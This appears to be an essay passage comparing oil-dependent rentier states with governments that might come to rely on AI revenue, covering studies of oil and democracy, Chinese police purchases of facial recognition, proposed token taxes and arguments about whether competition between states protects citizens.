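Rentier states get most of their income from a resource, usually oil, and little from taxing their people's work. They offer the best evidence on what happens when governments need their people less.

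### How oil weakens the bargain with citizens

A government that relies on taxes has to keep its people productive and fairly willing to pay. Citizens can therefore ask for something in return, such as schools, fair courts or a vote. A government that relies on oil needs only enough workers to extract and ship it. It can also use the proceeds to keep army officers and rich families loyal.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes public services as government investments in future taxpayers. Suppose that schooling a child costs $50,000 and raises her lifetime earnings by $200,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $60,000, a gain of $10,000. If machines take over much of the work she trained for and the rise in her earnings falls to $100,000, the government gets back only $30,000 and loses $20,000. It may still pay for her schooling because voters demand it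 or because officials care about children.

### What happened in the oil states

Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But many of them were autocracies before anyone found oil there. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, in some cases back to 1800, and reported in 2011 that rising resource income did not generally make them more autocratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen reanalysed the same data and found that oil did hinder democracy, but only from about the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and began to keep profits that had gone to foreign companies.

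If Ross and Andersen are right, the danger depends on who collects the money. An AI industry that paid little tax would not make its home government a rentier, though it would create other problems.

How democratic a country is to begin with also matters. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not.

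Oil income doesn't determine how a ruler treats his people either. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country throughout. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89.

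Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, attribute much of the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion, so he had good reason to win people over with clinics and schools. The president of Equatorial Guinea built up his security services and kept the oil money within a small circle. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because such a government could spot most plots early and might put down the rest with drones.

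Norway is the usual counter-example. Oil supplies about 30% of its government's revenue, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia. Its state investment fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per resident. The country is among the richest and most democratic in the world. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that when Norway found oil, it had already been a stable democracy since 1905 and had capable officials and little corruption.

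But Norway's government still gets most of its revenue from elsewhere, largely by taxing what its people earn and buy. It also needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the police. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can manage a large resource income well, but we can learn much less from it about a government that hardly needs its people.

No rich democracy is close to that position yet. In 2022 the average OECD country got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes and about half from income tax and social security contributions. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a shift in this balance towards that of the oil states.

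### Three versions of the argument for AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* has the widest scope of the three. It argues that the economy, culture and the state have served people tolerably well because each has depended on them. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. People who lost their wages to AI would also lose most of their influence over what companies produce. Companies could then use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

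Culture loses a safeguard in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one that harmed everybody. All of this could happen without a plot, because companies and governments that refused to hand work over to AI would fall behind those that agreed to. Each would have a reason to hand work over even if they all disliked the result.

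Fixing one of these systems can put more strain on another. A government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income would replace the lost wages, but citizens would then depend on the government for their living, and the government would no longer need their taxes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption matters because if AI stalled while a fifth of essential work still needed people, those workers could strike, and a government would have to listen to them.

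Drago and Laine make a narrower argument about incentives. They compare AI to oil because both need a lot of capital and tend to end up under the control of a few organisations. They expect AI's effects to be worse, because a ruler with oil money still needs officials and soldiers, whom AI could replace. Oil also runs out, which is why Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries that employ its people. A government that lived on income from AI would not have this reason to build them.

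Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, an essay by an Oxford economist, explores what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He describes three mechanisms that could amplify AI's effects:

- **Concentration.** Governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules in order to compete with China. The companies buy up energy suppliers and chipmakers, and raise prices for customers that can no longer work without them.
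- **Broken institutions.** Elites accepted public education and welfare partly because they needed workers and feared revolution. Once AI removes both reasons, they undo these reforms.
- **Falling human ability.** People stop learning skills in which AI beats them, which makes it easier for AI to replace them.

Carvalho illustrates the third mechanism with a student deciding whether to learn programming. If an AI system improves from beating half of human programmers to beating 85%, fewer students learn to program. The same system might then beat 95% of the next generation without having improved. This mechanism is the most speculative of the three, and Carvalho acknowledges that AI currently makes people more productive in several jobs, including programming.

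Concentration depends on whether leading companies can keep their advantage. If anyone could build and run human-level AI cheaply, those companies could not threaten to cut off a customer or a country. Carvalho thought such wide access had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in January 2025. The other two mechanisms would work even in a competitive market.

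| | What drives the change | What happens to government revenue | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Competition to replace people in the economy, culture and the state | It comes increasingly from AI profits | Measuring human influence and protecting it in all three |
| Drago and Laine | Governments and companies gain less from investing in people | It comes increasingly from AI companies | AI that adds to people's work, protection against disasters and stronger democracy |
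| Carvalho | Concentrated power, broken institutions and falling skills | It may shrink | Competition policy, stronger democracy and national AI systems |

The three versions disagree most about money. Carvalho expects income tax revenue to fall just as more people need welfare, so the government has to make a deal with the AI companies, giving those companies a say in public spending. The government might later lose the revenue from that deal too. For example, a family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits and its workers' wages. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax.

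A government in that position would be poor, whereas rentier states are usually rich. The record of the oil states is therefore better evidence for the other two versions than for Carvalho's.

### Facial recognition in China

The best measurements of a government using AI against unrest come from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of Chinese police. It collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and matched them with contracts that local police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies.

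Unrest led to more purchases. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit smaller than a province) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest began.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside officials' control. A statistical procedure selected the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements and their combinations, taking into account whether people elsewhere in China were protesting the same day. The unrest predicted by the weather raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

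Testing whether the technology worked was harder, because police buy most of it where they expect unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared the effect of protest-prone weather in different places. The same weather produced less unrest where security agencies had already bought more facial recognition. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which suggests that the policing mattered and not just the area's wealth or modernity.

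Agencies that bought more of the technology also hired fewer police afterwards, and a larger share of those they hired went into skilled desk jobs. This is a small example of a government needing fewer people to keep control.

The companies also gained. Two years after its first security contract from an area with high unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, including some for commercial customers. Its chance of starting to export roughly tripled, and companies without contracts did not seem to suffer. Carvalho cites later work by the same researchers showing that China sells this technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

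Nicholas I of Russia had reason to fear railways because they could help his opponents organise. Facial recognition, by contrast, makes rulers more secure, so the political replacement effect gives them no reason to block it. For the selection argument, facial recognition is a clear case of a state absorbing a new technology and growing stronger, to the detriment of citizens who wanted to protest.

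Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, and their data on unrest end in 2020. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against pandemic lockdowns despite the cameras. Police later traced some of them, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The protests were probably not the main reason, because the virus was spreading too fast to contain and the lockdowns were expensive. But the protests show that surveillance on that scale could not prevent a large protest when enough people were angry at once. Newer AI can also search messages and combine many sources of data, so older results may understate what police can do now.

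### Votes and institutions

Democracies already give political power to many people who do no paid work. Retired people pay little tax on wages and don't serve in the army, but they vote in large numbers. Carvalho cites research finding that higher Social Security payments can explain the whole fall in poverty among old people in the United States, from 30% in 1967 to 13% in 2000. Governments do support at least some people who have stopped producing, though votes are unlikely to be the only reason, since workers have parents and expect to retire themselves.

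*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that elections might continue but would matter less. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, and voters would find the resulting decisions hard to follow or challenge. Election results also need people to enforce them, and a ruler with automated forces might not need those people's consent. The Estates of Brandenburg had a formal right to approve taxes, but it gave them little power once the elector's soldiers could collect the money without their approval.

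Institutions can also outlast the economic conditions that produced them. Norway found its first large oilfield in 1969 and is still a democracy more than half a century later. Drago and Laine accept that institutions and cultures change slowly, but expect incentives to outweigh them in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming pushed most societies towards rigid hierarchies and that industry later gave an advantage to states with educated and fairly free populations.

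The change could take generations, which would give democracies time to adapt. But Norway's institutions survived oil wealth with Norwegians working in them. Its judges, tax inspectors and police officers are also voters with families, and they can refuse an improper order. Keeping people in such posts would preserve some of that protection, but the temptation to replace them with cheaper AI would grow every year.

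### Taxing AI early

A third reply is that governments can secure the public's share of AI's profits while they still need the public. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), whose paper *Position* argues for research on "token taxes", want laws securing that share in place before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens.

They use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of output:

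$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and $\varepsilon$ measures how readily taxable work shrinks in response to tax. If $\varepsilon=1$, the limit is 37.5% of output when capital receives 40% of income, about 17% when it receives 80%, and less than 5% when it receives 95%, so governments would have to tax something other than work.

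AI companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a language model processes. A 10% token tax on a customer's $100 bill would give $10 to the government of the country where the customer lives. A country without any AI companies could therefore collect the tax, and a company couldn't avoid it by moving its data centres abroad.

A token tax would be difficult to collect. Companies could under-report tokens, especially the reasoning tokens that customers never see. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers check the count, with a standard charge for each type of model as a fallback and a full inspection as a last resort. They concede that only full inspection would work at present. A business that ran an open model on its own computers would avoid the tax unless governments tracked advanced chips. The United States might also retaliate against countries that taxed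 its companies, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services.

One proposal is to tax tokens rather than computation, because a more efficient model might do the same job with half the computation, which would halve a tax on computation. But the proposed token tax is a percentage of the bill, so it would also fall by half if the company passed on its savings by halving its price.

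Another weakness of token taxes is that they would fall only on final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no token tax on the AI. General consumption taxes would still apply to what the company sold, but the token tax would miss much of the work that AI took over.

Even a well-designed tax would leave the government dependent on AI revenue, the kind of dependence that makes rentier states dangerous. How the law used the money would matter as much as the tax rate. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Candidates have promised larger dividends ever since, so voters still have influence, but the early law did not stop a later government from cutting the payments.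 A constitutional right to them would be harder to take away.

### Would competition punish states that neglect their people?

Drago and Laine think competition between states could push them all to neglect their people. They draw on *Anarchy as Architect*, an article by Morgan MacInnes and others in International Studies Quarterly (2024), which argues that states can't freely choose how to organise themselves because they must keep up with their rivals. Bronze was effective but scarce, so bronze weapons favoured small warrior elites. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population, and power spread more widely.

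*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post, applies similar reasoning to AI. It suggests that guns helped democracies by making large numbers of willing soldiers valuable, and that drones and robots may reverse this. One commenter objected that pikemen and archers were beating knights by about 1500, but this did not lead to democracy. The Dutch and Prussian armies of the 1740s support the objection, because they were equally large relative to their populations but served very different governments. The need for soldiers may give people leverage, but they also have to organise well enough to use it.

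Another commenter argued that a government would still need its people's acceptance, because no practical number of robots could protect mines and other resources against a hostile population. The commenter made an exception for a ruler willing to kill or expel the inhabitants. Most rulers would lose a lot by doing that, but on this argument the need for acceptance protects people only from rulers who are unwilling to do it.

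Whether a state gains by neglecting its people depends on how the returns from spending on them compare with the returns from spending on machines. Suppose one state spends 30% of its resources on its people and the rest on machines, while a rival of equal size spends everything on machines. If each dollar spent on people returns $1.50 after ten years and each dollar spent on machines returns $1.20, the first state grows by 29% and the rival by 20%, so caring for people is an advantage. If AI changes the returns to $0.50 and $1.60, the first state grows by 27% and the rival by 60%, and after 30 years the rival is twice as large.

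But an AI economy might be so rich that supporting everyone comfortably took only 2% of the state's resources. With the same returns, the generous state would be just 4% smaller than its rival after 30 years. Competition would then give states little reason to cut this support and no reason to provide it, so people's welfare would depend mainly on what their rulers wanted and whether anyone could still remove those rulers.

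A state that fell behind might also survive, because conquest has been rare since 1945. Oman and Equatorial Guinea treated their people very differently for decades, and both states have survived. Such weak pressure to compete gives rulers little excuse for neglecting their people, except perhaps where two rivals are close enough to fear a war. It also gives citizens little protection from neglect, since a state can fail most of its people for 40 years and keep its territory, United Nations seat and president.
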